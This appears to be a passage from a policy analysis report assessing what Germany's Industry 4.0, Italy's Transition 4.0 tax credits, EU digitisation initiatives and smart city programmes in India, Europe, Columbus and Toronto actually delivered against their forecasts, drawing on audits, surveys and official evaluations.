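In April 2011, three Germans published a short article announcing a fourth industrial revolution, which they called Industrie 4.0. Henning Kagermann was a physicist who had run the software company SAP, Wolfgang Wahlster was a professor of artificial intelligence, and Wolf-Dieter Lukas was a senior official at the federal research ministry. Two days after the article appeared, Chancellor Angela Merkel used the name when she opened the Hanover trade fair, the main showcase for German machine makers, and other governments soon picked it up.

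The "4.0" refers to a fourth industrial revolution, after those that brought steam power, assembly lines and computer-controlled machines. In this one, machines, products and orders would exchange data over networks. When a customer orders a pump with an unusual valve, a planner in an ordinary factory fits the order into the schedule and a worker sets up each machine for it. In an Industry 4.0 factory, the half-finished pump would carry a tag with its specification. Each machine would read the tag, adjust itself and report when it had finished, and if one broke down, software would send the pump to another. The unusual pump would then cost little more to make than one of a thousand ordinary ones.

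Some of this was already common. Car makers had long put a barcode on each chassis and built cars to individual orders, and engineers were using machine data to plan repairs. The founders wanted to extend such links to whole factories, and then to suppliers and delivery companies.

### Who wanted a fourth industrial revolution?

The founders had technical backgrounds, but the timing owed much to economics. After the financial crisis of 2008–09, consulting firms published studies that showed old industrial countries losing ground to Asia, and urged them to take manufacturing seriously again. In January 2011, three months before Merkel's speech, the World Economic Forum started three initiatives on manufacturing, with Volkswagen, Bosch and Daimler among the participants. Large companies and their advisers were already spreading this story before it got its German name.

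In *Industry 4.0 as policy-driven discourse to institutionalize innovation systems in manufacturing*, Reischauer (2018) describes Industry 4.0 as a policy-driven discourse that aims to bind companies, universities and politicians into lasting innovation networks. He argues that calling it a revolution does little to explain what it is. In *Industrie 4.0 als Technologieversprechen*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2016) treats it as a promise that gives very different groups a common point of reference. He argues that it won wide acceptance because its promoters kept it general and detached it from the circumstances of particular factories.

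The promoters' 2013 strategy paper promised energy savings, help with an ageing workforce and a better balance between work and private life, but gave few details on how a factory would achieve them all at once. Trade unions could join because the promoters insisted that factories would still need people.

None of this shows that the technology was useless, since a government can use a vague story to organise companies around something useful. Promoters said Industry 4.0 aimed for both cooperation and an industrial revolution. The number of partners and shared standards is a fair measure of cooperation, but an industrial revolution should lead factories to produce noticeably more with the same people and machines.

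### What the German government paid for

A 2012 action plan made a modest first commitment of up to €200 million for research by consortia of companies and institutes. In 2013 three industry associations opened a joint office, Plattform Industrie 4.0, and in 2015 the economics and research ministers joined its leadership. Its working groups drew up a reference architecture, a shared map of how the parts of a networked factory fit together. They also developed the Asset Administration Shell, a standard digital description of a machine or component that any manufacturer's software can read. Without a shared standard, a factory that buys a press from one supplier and a robot from another has to pay engineers to make the two exchange data.

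There was also a large effort to show companies what Industry 4.0 meant in practice. *Industrie 4.0 konkret* (Pfeiffer and Huchler, 2018) describes impressive investment in learning and model factories, along with a great many studies and conferences. The government opened regional advice centres for small and medium-sized firms.

*Pro-Productivity Policies in Germany* (Niebel, 2025) describes two further schemes for such firms. Go-digital paid for consultants from 2017, and Digital Jetzt gave grants for digital equipment and training from 2020. The government has since ended both, but the advice centres remain open under the name Mittelstand-Digital Innovation Hubs. Niebel also cites evidence that grants like these can slow the spread of newer technology by encouraging firms to buy their own hardware instead of renting more advanced cloud services.

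The standards and advice centres would be useful even without an industrial revolution, because factories always need machines from different makers to work together. The value of the equipment grants depended more on whether the Industry 4.0 frame was right about what firms should buy.

### What the forecasters promised for 2025

In 2014 Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, and a research institute of the Fraunhofer Society published the most quoted German forecast. They predicted €78 billion of extra output by 2025 in six industries, with growth of up to 30 per cent in mechanical engineering. They then assumed that other industries would gain proportionally half as much, which brought the total to €267.5 billion. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group predicted that Industry 4.0 would raise employment in German manufacturing by 6 per cent within ten years. In the same year McKinsey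 estimated that connected devices would be worth up to $11 trillion a year worldwide by 2025. Bitkom's members sell digital technology and the two consulting firms sell advice on it, so none of the three was neutral.

The forecast gain of €267.5 billion from Industry 4.0 was about a tenth of Germany's annual output at the time. The whole economy grew by roughly 11 per cent after inflation between 2013 and 2024, so the forecast could be right only if Industry 4.0 had produced nearly all of that growth. Mechanical engineering output was lower in 2024 than in 2018. Manufacturing employment rose until about 2019, then fell back to roughly its 2015 level.

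The pandemic, the loss of cheap Russian gas and competition from China explain much of this disappointment, and nobody knows whether German industry would have done worse without networked machines. But the forecasts were poorly founded even before these shocks. The Bitkom total rested on an assumed multiplier for most of the economy and did not subtract what companies would have to spend on new equipment.

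The promoters also hoped that networked factories would bring work back from abroad. Kinkel (2019), in *Zusammenhang von Industrie 4.0 und Rückverlagerungen ausländischer Produktionsaktivitäten nach Deutschland*, found that firms using networked production were more likely to have brought production back to Germany, partly because automation had made their German plants more productive. The effect on jobs was probably small, since only one firm in ten was moving production abroad and about 3 per cent were bringing it back.

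### How many factories adopted it?

Another Fraunhofer institute, ISI, asks a representative sample of 1,600 German manufacturers every few years which technologies they use. Its readiness index combines answers about seven digital production technologies, so it measures technology in use rather than plans or enthusiasm. *Industrie 4.0 quo vadis* (Fraunhofer ISI, 2020) compared the 2015 and 2018 surveys and concluded that the fourth industrial revolution was still at its beginning, despite considerable progress.

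Progress then slowed. According to *(r)Evolution 4.0* (Lerch, Jäger and Horvat, 2024), the index rose by 12 per cent between 2015 and 2018 but by only 5 per cent between 2018 and 2022, a drop from about 4 per cent a year to little more than 1 per cent. After 2018 a fairly small number of companies made most of the progress, while the majority stood still, and hardly any firms introduced the most advanced applications. Fraunhofer ISI's *Digital revolution or evolution* gives the same two percentages for small and medium-sized firms alone, so the exact figure for all manufacturers is uncertain, but both publications show the slowdown.

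ISI's researchers attribute much of the slowdown to the pandemic. Small firms had been catching up with large ones until 2018, but their sales fell during the lockdowns and they put off investment, while large firms had the resources to keep investing. This is plausible, but the surveys have no data between 2018 and 2022, so they cannot show how much of the slowdown came before March 2020.

Lerch, Horvat and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalization and De-Digitalization*, followed individual companies from one survey to the next and found that a relevant share, mostly small or medium-sized firms, were using fewer digital technologies than before. Lerch, who led the research, explains that digital equipment needs continual changes and further investment after installation, more than older machinery does. The American grants for community networks ran into the same difficulty in the 1990s. A grant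 that covers only the purchase price may leave a small firm with a system it can't afford to keep running.

Lerch and colleagues also found that a firm's productivity and sales growth influenced how far it progressed with Industry 4.0. This makes simple comparisons between adopters and other firms misleading. If productive firms are the ones that buy networked machines, adopters will look more productive even when the machines have not raised their productivity.

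### Why machine makers' productivity fell

Mechanical engineering firms should have benefited twice, since they both use and sell networked machines. Yet the sector's measured productivity fell in the years after the financial crisis, while exports and profits grew and employment reached a record. A machine builders' foundation asked ZEW, an economic research centre in Mannheim, and Fraunhofer ISI to find out why. ZEW's *Digitalisation Promises Productivity Gains in the Mechanical Engineering Sector* summarises their answer.

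The researchers tested seven explanations and found support for four. Firms had begun paying for digitalisation before it brought returns. They earned more abroad but did the research, design and marketing in Germany, so the German figures included the costs without all the profits. Services, which are hard to automate, made up more of their business. Official statistics also probably overstated price rises. If a new machine costs 10 per cent more and works 10 per cent better, its real price hasn't changed, but statisticians who miss the improvement will record inflation instead of growth. The researchers rejected the idea that making more customised products, down to single items, had held productivity back.

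Two of the four explanations concern how statisticians compile the figures, so the industry was probably doing better than the figures suggested. Only the point about early digital investment is about Industry 4.0, and it is partly a prediction. The foundation's chairman, who said digitalisation would bring productivity gains in the medium and long term, was speaking for a body that represents companies selling the equipment.

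Niebel's economy-wide figures partly support both optimists and sceptics. During the 2010s, additional computing equipment and software contributed surprisingly little to the growth of German output per hour. But Germany did much better than France, Italy or Britain on total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra equipment and better-qualified workers do not explain. The figures may understate computing's contribution, because statisticians don't count rented cloud services as investment.

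### The European Commission's €50 billion

The European Commission drew partly on the German strategy when it launched Digitising European Industry in April 2016. It hoped to mobilise close to €50 billion of public and private investment within five years. Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres where companies could get advice and try out equipment, were a central part of the plan. The Commission could not make governments take part, because industrial policy belongs mainly to the member states.

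The European Court of Auditors' *Digitising European Industry* (2020) reviews the EU initiative of that name, drawing on visits to Germany, Hungary, Poland and Portugal. It judges the initiative soundly based, and officials and companies in all four countries supported it. But the Commission had not set out the results it expected, or indicators and targets for them. Its main target was an amount of spending, which governments and companies could reach without any factory becoming more productive.

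The auditors couldn't check regional spending on the initiative either. It began halfway through the EU's seven-year budget, so member states had no duty to record which regional projects belonged to it. The auditors spoke to eight authorities that managed regional funds, and two had never heard of the initiative before the audit. More than €20 billion of regional money was available for digital investment, but the Commission had not contacted any of the eight about using it. Portugal did track its Industry 4.0 projects, but the records the auditors describe cover applications, investment and grants, not what the projects achieved.

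The figures are clearer for the research money that the Commission managed itself, some of which it relabelled. The Commission had promised €5 billion for partnerships with industry in fields such as robotics and 5G, but it reached that total only by counting €980 million from 2014 and 2015, before the initiative existed.

By the end of 2019, 498 hubs had registered in an online catalogue, but 189 of them were still in preparation. Organisations assessed themselves against the criteria, and consultants then checked the information from their desks. The Commission proposed replacing the catalogue with a selected network of 128 to 260 hubs from 2021. The auditors also found that neither the Commission nor the countries they visited shared their experience of failed approaches, so other governments could not learn from it.

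### What Italy's tax relief achieved

Italy spent far more than Germany and let companies choose what to buy. From 2017, under a scheme called hyper-depreciation, a company that bought approved digital equipment could deduct 250 per cent of the cost from taxable profits over time. On a €100,000 machine, the extra deduction of €150,000 saved €36,000 at the 24 per cent corporate tax rate.

In 2020 the government replaced the scheme with a tax credit called Transition 4.0, worth 40 per cent of the price for most purchases and 50 per cent in 2021. A machine qualified only if it exchanged data with the factory's other systems. Small firms in southern Italy could combine the credit with a regional one and recover up to 95 per cent of the price in 2021. At that rate, a firm could justify buying a machine even if it expected little gain in productivity.

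Early evaluations were favourable. *The Impact of Digitalization Policies* (Bratta, Romano and colleagues, 2020) linked tax returns to hiring records and judged hyper-depreciation an effective way to encourage digital investment, with a positive net effect. One of the researchers worked for Confindustria, the main employers' federation. The journal version, *Assessing the impact of digital technology diffusion policies* (2023), claimed only that the investment was "positively correlated with employment growth". The later wording is safer, because companies that buy new machines are often growing already. According to Mariani (2024), the researchers found that companies hired new workers, especially young people and not always at good pay, and found no sign that machines had displaced workers.

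A committee drawn from two ministries and the central bank published the official final evaluation in May 2026. According to the Bank of Italy and Italian Ministry of Economy and Finance's *Transition 4.0 Plan* (2026), companies accrued about €35 billion in credits between 2020 and 2023. Around 80 per cent was for physical equipment and about 8 per cent for training.

Any company could claim the credit, so the committee had to build a comparison group. It weighted the companies that didn't claim so that their combined investment before 2020 followed the same path as that of the companies that did. The estimated effect is any later gap between the two groups. This method accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as better management, but a company whose prospects suddenly improved might have bought machines and grown even without the credit. The committee added further controls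 for this, and the investment results barely changed.

| Firm size | Investment rate before 2020 (% of assets a year) | Increase due to the credit (percentage points) | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 5.2 | 3.5–4.0 | None found |
| Small | 4.4 | 1.5–1.7 | About 2%, only for firms that began in 2020 |
| Medium | 3.9 | 0.7 | None found |
| Large | 3.4 | 0.4 | None found; a fall for firms that began in 2021 |

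The credit clearly led companies to invest more, and the smallest responded most. The committee estimates that each euro of credit led to roughly €1.50 of extra investment. As the credits covered a little over a third of the price on average, companies would probably have done slightly less than half of the subsidised spending anyway. Employment at the companies that claimed it rose by between 0.7 and 3.4 per cent, at a cost of €109,000 to €270,000 per additional job.

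Output per worker rose in some groups of smaller firms, as expected when each worker has more machinery. Total factor productivity, which accounts for the extra machinery, hardly changed. This finding is more credible because it comes from the government that paid for the scheme.

The committee suggests that companies bought machines and neglected training, software and reorganisation. But it found no productivity gains either among companies with more skilled workers or among those that had made other digital investments. A shortage of training may therefore be part of the explanation, but the committee's results don't confirm it.

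In 2024 the Italian government added another credit, Transition 5.0, for investments that served green goals. Capacci and Scinetti (2025), in *La partenza a rilento di Transizione 5.0*, describe a slow start after the wide take-up of the earlier schemes and attribute it to more complicated paperwork and a late decree, not to smaller incentives.

### Are the gains still on their way?

Ten years after the launch of Industry 4.0, Kagermann and Wahlster judged that it had become reality in newly built factories and that older ones were steadily adding sensors and connections. They thought industry had largely completed the first stage, making production data available in digital form. But people still had to interpret most of the data, and they expected artificial intelligence to take over that work in the next decade, with substantial public funding for research. They cited more than 1,000 project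 consortia, 10,000 conferences and 100,000 publications as signs of success, but did not estimate what factories had gained in output or cost.

Their account is consistent with the survey evidence, since a few advanced factories can thrive while most firms change little. It is also compatible with the strongest defence of the programme, that large gains come late. When a factory adopts a new technology, staff spend time learning it and managers redesign the work around it. Statisticians count those hours as input but don't count what people learn as output, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and people make similar arguments about AI.

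The Italian committee considered this reply but would not rely on it without evidence. The committee's own results offer slight support for it. Among the smallest firms, those that first claimed in 2020 raised output per worker by about 6.5 per cent, against 3.6 per cent for those that first claimed in 2021. That could mean gains grow with time, or that keener and better-run firms claimed first.

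Predictions of gains from Industry 4.0 are hard to refute if they have no deadline. *Gesellschaftswissenschaftliche Perspektiven auf Industrie 4.0* cites a 2016 forecast that Industry 4.0 would reach its economic goal in 2025 at the earliest, but the forecast gave no latest date.

Researchers could settle much of the question by following the same companies for longer. If the gains are only delayed, firms that installed the equipment early should pull further ahead of similar firms each year, with the largest gains at those that also trained staff and reorganised the work. If the machines do little for an average factory, the gap should stay near zero over time. Researchers would need records of when each firm installed a technology, whether the firm later abandoned it, and what it spent on training.

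ISI's panel already covers adoption and abandonment, and researchers could match it with company accounts. Italy's tax records go back to the first buyers in 2017, whose machines have now run for about nine years. The 2026 evaluation couldn't test that group cleanly because many of them also claimed the later credit. Comparing firms that bought only once, in 2017 or 2018, with similar firms that never bought would come close to a clean test.

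## What was left when the smart city programmes ended?

While Germany was promoting networked factories, technology companies were offering cities much the same idea under the name "smart city". Sensors in water mains, rubbish bins, buses and traffic lights would send readings to a control room, where software would show them all on one map. When pressure dropped in a water main, an engineer would see where the leak was and could send a crew the same day, without waiting for a resident to complain.

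IBM probably did the most to spread the smart city story. In late 2008, as the financial crisis cut its corporate customers' budgets, it began a campaign called Smarter Planet and soon directed much of it at mayors. It offered free consulting to 100 cities and built Rio de Janeiro a control room, which opened at the end of 2010 with staff from about 30 agencies. Cisco and Siemens promoted similar systems, and all three companies described a future in which cities would need their products.

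### India's Smart Cities Mission

India made one of the largest public commitments to smart cities. In 2014 a government concept note promised a quality of life comparable with "any developed European city", according to *Why 'Smart Cities' Project never took off in India* (South First, 2025), an opinion piece by Aakar Patel, who chairs Amnesty International India. By the launch in June 2015 the government had settled on the more modest aim of using "smart solutions" to improve water, electricity, sanitation and other basic services. Patel writes that municipalities were already trying to provide these services.

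The Standing Committee on Housing and Urban Affairs' *Smart Cities Mission* (2024), an evaluation by members of both houses of India's parliament, describes how the programme worked. The central government set aside ₹48,000 crore (then about $7.5 billion; a crore is ten million) over five years, or up to ₹500 crore for each of 100 cities. State and local governments had to match the money. Cities competed by submitting written proposals, and the ministry chose the winners in rounds between 2016 and 2018. Each winner set up a company to run its projects, and the state and the municipality owned equal shares in the company.

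Most of the planned money was for rebuilding one district as a model for the rest of the city, and the remainder was for applying technology citywide. Cities could hire consultants from a ministry-approved panel. Foreign bodies also offered help with the proposals, including the US Trade and Development Agency, which exists partly to help American companies export.

### Ninety-six per cent of what?

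The government extended the Smart Cities Mission's deadline several times, finally to March 2025. Down To Earth's *only 18 out of 100 cities have completed smart cities mission projects* describes progress as of that month. The Free Press Journal's *SCM's 7,741 Projects Amounting To ₹1,55,386 Crore Completed* reports that a minister told parliament cities had completed 7,741 of 8,064 projects, or 96 per cent, by December 2025. The two figures are compatible because the first treats a city as unfinished even if only one of its projects is late, while the second counts individual projects. In March 2025 the 82 unfinished cities had 559 projects left, about seven each.

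Neither figure compares the results with the proposals that won the cities their places, which listed 5,151 projects worth ₹205,018 crore. By December 2025 the list had grown to 8,064 projects, but their total value had fallen to ₹164,811 crore, so the average project had shrunk from about ₹40 crore to ₹20 crore. The finished projects were worth ₹155,386 crore, which is 94 per cent of the revised total and 76 per cent of the original one. Prices rose in the meantime, so the gap is wider after adjusting for inflation.

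The ministry encouraged cities to change their project lists. In May 2023 its secretary told the committee that cities had no chance of finishing a sewerage project they hadn't started with a year to go, and that officials had helped cities choose projects they could complete. This was sensible advice for closing the programme on time, but many Indian cities badly need sewers. Raipur had planned 72 projects worth ₹3,940 crore and took up 340 worth ₹1,734 crore. A few cities chose fewer, larger projects instead, including Agra, which spent more than planned on about half as many.

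The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Smart City Mission in Haryana* reports that Faridabad and Karnal, two cities in that northern state, shelved 54 of their 103 planned projects and added 118 new ones. By June 2024 they had finished 112 projects, two thirds of the revised list. These were worth ₹962 crore, a quarter of the original plan's ₹3,897 crore. The largest item dropped was a ₹965 crore property development in Faridabad that private partners would have paid for.

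The ministry defended the changes as a response to land disputes, unworkable projects and needs that shifted during the pandemic. Cities had written their proposals to win a competition, so many probably deserved revision. But because cities could change their project lists, completing a list doesn't show that a city delivered the projects that won it the money.

Cities in the southern state of Karnataka had completed 891 of 917 projects, or 97 per cent, by March 2025. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Smart City Mission* (2025) finds that the state's seven cities had achieved 68 of the 135 goals in their original proposals by mid-2024. The state government replied that nobody should expect one programme to meet so many long-term goals. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason to give the project completion rate less weight when judging the programme.

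### How much of it was smart?

The Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs' *Achievements under Smart Cities Mission* (2025) breaks down the cost by sector. The shares below are based on the sectors' combined cost of ₹159,407 crore, slightly less than the ministry's total for the mission.

| What cities paid for | Cost (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply, sewers, drains and waste | 46,728 | 29% |
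| Roads, footpaths and public transport | 37,304 | 23% |
| Digital systems for municipal government | 16,256 | 10% |
| Street lights, solar power and gas pipes | 13,857 | 9% |
| Classrooms, libraries and health centres | 12,073 | 8% |
| Control rooms | 11,775 | 7% |
| Markets and other projects that raise revenue | 11,074 | 7% |
| Parks, public spaces and lakes | 10,340 | 6% |

The control rooms and digital government systems clearly fit the frame. Together they cost ₹28,031 crore, or 18 per cent. The full digital share is somewhat higher, because some road projects include traffic sensors and some water projects include monitoring equipment.

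Karnataka's figures suggest it was not much higher. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Projects and Monitoring* counts 238 projects in the state under the part of the mission meant to apply technology across whole cities. Only 50 were digital, and the others included battery-powered rickshaws and bus shelters. In the six cities with cost figures, the digital projects took about 11 per cent of the money.

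Cities also counted projects that drew on other government programmes. By December 2023, these made up 29 per cent of the mission's cost, compared with the 21 per cent cities had planned. The Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian advocacy group, points out that this makes it hard to separate new from existing investment. Private partners were supposed to cover about a fifth of the cost but covered 6 per cent, and half the cities had no projects with private partners.

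Patel's main complaint is that the money went to areas that were already well developed. In Bengaluru the mission paid for work on Church Street and other central roads that were already better than most of the city's. In Delhi the chosen area was that of the New Delhi Municipal Council, the most developed part of the capital region. Model districts make this likely, because a city that needs a showpiece quickly has reason to choose a place where the basics already work.

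### Inside the control rooms

All 100 cities now have a control room, at an average cost of about ₹118 crore. The parliamentary committee praised the way cities used them to manage the pandemic. In ordinary times, the control rooms' value depends on whether the street equipment works and whether other departments share their data.

Faridabad opened its control room in February 2020. On 26 October 2023 auditors checked the cameras at 25 road junctions and found that no junction had all its cameras working. At 12 of them, every camera had failed. The control room's automatic report for the same day listed all of these cameras as working. A year earlier the police had found 233 working cameras where the city company had reported 695. Officials blamed power failures, theft and roadworks that cut cables. These causes are plausible, but they don't explain why the report was wrong.

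Karnataka's seven control rooms opened between ten months and more than three years late. In Hubballi-Dharwad, neither the police nor the rapid bus service had connected its cameras. In Mangaluru, tracking devices worked in 114 of 118 waste trucks but in only 8 of 35 buses, and the passenger information systems did not work at any of the five bus shelters that auditors visited.

Five of the cities also needed a shared data centre. In March 2019 a contractor agreed to build it within nine months, but it was still incomplete five years later. By then Cisco had announced that it would stop selling and supporting the system's core software from December 2024, and the contractor had to propose another company's product.

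Auditors look for faults, and some of their verdicts are harsh. They concluded that none of four Karnataka cities had used its waste-tracking equipment and that the ₹15.4 crore spent on it was wasted. But by their own count, workers in one of the four, Belagavi, were scanning 55 to 72 per cent of the electronic tags on houses. The more serious problems were organisational. The promise of a single map depended on police, bus companies and water engineers handing over their data, and some refused for security reasons or had no system ready to connect.

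### What parliament asked for

The parliamentary committee made 14 recommendations in February 2024. It criticised the changing project lists, the weak capacity of small cities, the lack of private finance and the rapid turnover of the city companies' chief executives. The ministry's secretary had told the committee that chief executives in the worst-performing ordinary cities changed every six months or sooner. The committee also wanted a plan for maintaining the digital equipment, which needs servicing more often than a road does. It asked for an outside assessment of the mission's projects, followed by a second phase in more cities.

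The government replied in July. The Standing Committee on Housing and Urban Affairs' *Action Taken by the Government on the recommendations* (2024), published in December, notes that the reply ignored the committee's request for an outside assessment and repeats the request. The ministry also said in the reply that 29 research institutes were close to finishing 50 studies of the mission's effects. These studies could be valuable, but they were part of the ministry's own initiative, and the committee asked to see the results. Members also cared about their own role, and the one reply they formally rejected concerned their demand for seats on state advisory bodies.

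The ministry also argued that the city companies had been effective, because small cities had completed nearly as large a share of their projects as big ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since each city could revise the list of projects used to calculate its share. Eight of the 15 cities the committee ranked lowest were in the north-east, even though the central government paid 90 per cent of the grant money there.

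### After the money stopped

Central funding for India's Smart Cities Mission ended on 31 March 2025. Project budgets covered five years of running costs, after which each city has to pay. As the mission was ending, ThePrint reported that most cities had handed their roads, drains and treatment plants to municipalities and other public bodies, while the city companies still ran nearly all the control rooms. Bhopal and Ahmedabad put part of their traffic fines towards the cost of running theirs. In 2022 a ministry official had told the committee that about a third of cities had good business plans for their control rooms.

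In June 2025 the ministry advised states to keep the companies for new urban projects. It wanted the control rooms to become "city operating systems", according to Construction World's *Centre Issues New Advisory to States on Repurposing Smart City SPVs*.

States have treated their smart city companies differently. In April 2026 Maharashtra removed the boards of its eight companies, transferred their powers to municipal commissioners and told them to wind up, according to Square Feat India's *Maharashtra winds down Smart City SPVs, hands charge to municipal commissioners* (2026). Managers of the Pune company, one of the eight, had told ThePrint that it would need public money for another year or two. In nearby Pimpri-Chinchwad, the municipality was left to pay to maintain a programme that had cost close to ₹980 crore. Critics had complained of incomplete and faulty work, including problems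 with the surveillance system, according to PropNewsTime.

Jammu and Kashmir did the opposite two months later. Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir* (2026) reports that the government made the Jammu and Srinagar companies permanent and gave them three years to become self-supporting, apart from a subsidy for electric bus tickets. It also ordered an independent committee to assess what the projects had achieved. The parliamentary committee had wanted something similar for the whole country.

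### Europe's Lighthouse cities

The European Commission paid for smaller experiments that stayed closer to the smart city frame. Between 2014 and 2020 it awarded €381 million to 18 "Lighthouse" projects, in which 48 cities tried out new technology for energy, buildings, transport and data. The projects also included 72 "Fellow" cities, which were meant to copy what worked.

The European Court of Auditors' special report *Smart cities* (24/2023) gives a fairly favourable account of the experiments. In the nine projects that had ended, cities had put 77 per cent of the planned solutions in place as intended and another 15 per cent in altered form. Barcelona fitted nine lampposts with wireless equipment and kept installing more after the project ended. Dresden added heat storage to a power plant, which cut its carbon dioxide emissions by more than 7,300 tonnes a year.

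The auditors could not measure what the programme had achieved as a whole. As with its factory initiative, the Commission had set no overall numerical targets, and each project chose its own indicators and baselines. Seven finished projects had good enough records to check. They met about two thirds of the targets they had set for themselves and partly met the rest.

The solutions spread slowly. In the finished projects, cities had copied less than a quarter of the planned solutions in every category the auditors examined. The grants did not pay for copying, and no participating city had found a private investor through the Commission's matchmaking service. In Vienna, an electric car-sharing scheme for social housing could not continue without its grant, but a redesigned version that operators later opened to a wider public lasted.

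The Smart Cities Marketplace's *Advancing Smart City solutions across Europe*, a later Commission assessment, is more positive. It counts more than 550 solutions in 134 cities between 2014 and 2025, and finds that many Lighthouse cities extended 40 to 60 per cent of theirs. But it also reports that only some of the Fellow cities turned their plans into projects. The findings rest partly on a survey that 31 cities answered, and cities with results to show were probably more willing to reply. The programme was also meant to get cities to copy schemes from other countries, which is harder than extending their own.

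### Columbus and Toronto

In December 2015 the US Department of Transportation offered $40 million to one medium-sized city to show what smart transport could do. Columbus, Ohio, beat 77 other applicants and received another $10 million from a company owned by Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft.

The driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, carried passengers for about two weeks in February 2020, until one fell from her seat and regulators suspended the service. The shuttle later delivered boxes of food. A trip-planning app attracted only about 1,000 downloads, and a service that drove pregnant women to medical appointments enrolled 143. The pandemic partly explains the low use, since few people were travelling in the programme's last year. A simpler app for finding and paying for parking did much better, and the city kept it after the grant ended in 2021.

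Toronto's smart district never got beyond a plan. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, an agency of three levels of government, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a 12-acre site on the lakeshore. Sidewalk Labs committed US$50 million to the planning and proposed heated pavements, robots that would move rubbish through tunnels, and sensors that would record how people used the streets.

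Residents and privacy experts asked who would control the data, and a former provincial privacy commissioner resigned as an adviser to the project. In June 2019 Sidewalk Labs published a plan of about 1,500 pages that proposed expanding the project to 190 acres. Waterfront Toronto limited the project to the original 12 acres and required it to follow existing privacy law. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty during the pandemic, and bore most of the loss.

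### Were the pipes and roads money saved?

India's smart city mission rested on the forecast that sensors and control rooms would run cities better, but cities mostly bought pipes, roads and parks. A critic can say that the frame failed, and the audits from Haryana and Karnataka give little sign so far that the forecast was right. A defender can reply that these purchases kept the money from being wasted, because a working sewer is clearly worth having even if the forecast was false.

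The smart city label deserves little credit for the sewers, though, because the Indian government would almost certainly have kept paying for pipes without it. From 2005 to 2014 the government ran an infrastructure programme in 65 cities, and raised its own planned share of the funding to about ₹66,000 crore, more than it later set aside for smart cities. In June 2015 it also launched a separate water and sewerage programme for 500 cities.

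The smart city label steered more than half of the mission's spending into selected districts. It also led cities to spend ₹28,031 crore on control rooms and digital systems, some of which they would have bought anyway. The same sum would have raised the mission's spending on water and sanitation by 60 per cent.

Ordinary infrastructure can fail as well. Belagavi laid more than five kilometres of water pipe in new ducts beside its roads, but nobody could use it because its pressure rating did not match the network it was meant to join. Hubballi-Dharwad spent ₹62.6 crore on a hospital upgrade, markets and small flats that then stood idle for more than two years. The cities had not checked with the departments that would use the pipes and buildings, which is also why several control rooms lacked data.

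In Toronto, governments kept their spending separate from the smart district. In 2017 they committed C$1.25 billion to protect the surrounding land from floods by digging a new mouth for the Don River. That work did not depend on sensors or Sidewalk Labs, and it continued after the company left. In 2022 Waterfront Toronto chose other developers to build housing on the smart district's 12-acre site.

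## Which commitments aged well, and what explains the difference?

The same frame often led a government to make both good and bad investments. Money for nanotechnology built laboratories that researchers still use heavily, but it also paid for commercialisation work whose results the programme's own reviewers could not trace. Comparing kinds of commitment is therefore more useful than ranking the five frames. The grades below reflect how much each commitment was used, how well it met its stated goals, and whether it would have been worthwhile even if the frame proved false. They are judgements, and the last column gives the strength of the evidence behind them.

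| Kind of commitment | Main examples | Still in use? | Met its goal? | Worth buying if the frame were false? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research facilities | Nanotechnology laboratories; MOSIS chip service | Yes, though the nanotechnology label survives | Yes | Probably | Good on use, but no comparison group |
| Training | Fifth Generation engineers; Alvey and nanotechnology researchers | Probably | Partly | Yes, at a reasonable price | Thin: mostly participants' opinions |
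| Open standards | Internet rules; Germany's standard description of machines | Yes for the Internet, unclear for factories | Yes for the Internet, unclear for factories | Yes | Good for the Internet, thin for factories |
| Connection subsidies | E-rate; South Korea's backbone | Yes | Yes on access, no on test scores | Partly | Good for the E-rate, thin for Korea |
| Subsidised digital equipment | Italy's tax credits; India's control rooms | Probably in Italy, patchy in India | Investment rose in Italy, productivity hardly did | Partly | Good for Italy, thin outside two Indian states |
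| Demonstration projects | Europe's Lighthouse cities; Columbus | A minority | Partly | Rarely | Thin: projects chose their own targets |
| Single-design hardware | Japan's inference machines | No | Partly | No | Good |
| Promotion of a branded sector | Industry 4.0 conferences and model factories; Europe's catalogue of hubs | Little, apart from German advice centres | Unknown | Rarely | Thin: sponsors counted events and members |

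The grades exclude India's sewers and roads because the government would have paid for most of them without the smart city label. The grades also don't account for cost, which was high for the skills that the Fifth Generation project left behind. A poor grade may just reflect a lack of records. Promotion may have persuaded thousands of companies to change how they work, but nobody tracked whether they did.

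### General-purpose assets

It is partly circular to explain the pattern by saying that general-purpose assets outlast frame-specific ones, because a general-purpose asset is by definition one that would be worth having even if the frame were false. A fair test has to look only at how assets were used and at the stated goals.

The nanotechnology laboratories and the inference machines fit the explanation well, but Belagavi's water pipe does not, because nobody could use it even though pipes are a general-purpose purchase.

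A larger sample comes from Japan in the years of the Fifth Generation project. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* examines about 145 research consortia that the Japanese government sponsored from 1980 onwards. It compares the patents of member firms with those of similar non-members, because strong firms were the most likely to join and would have patented a good deal anyway. Members gained in patents, but by only about 5 per cent in the strictest test. That test counted patents in the United States, where Japanese firms filed only for their more promising ideas.

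Consortia that did basic research performed best, which supports the general-purpose explanation. The support is modest because the firms' own research managers rated how basic the work was, and the ratings covered only 53 consortia.

American budget data support the same conclusion. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified every significant postwar change in research funding at five federal agencies, then tracked business productivity after the changes that seemed unrelated to the state of the economy. They estimate returns of 140 to 210 per cent on civilian research, considerably more than similar estimates for public infrastructure. They found little lasting gain from defence research within 15 years. Increases in civilian funding went more to basic research, while increases in defence funding went mostly to developing and improving products. They add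 that secrecy may limit the spread of defence research, or that its benefits may take longer to appear. The Internet's basic protocols came out of defence research, so which department pays probably matters less than the kind of work and how openly researchers share it.

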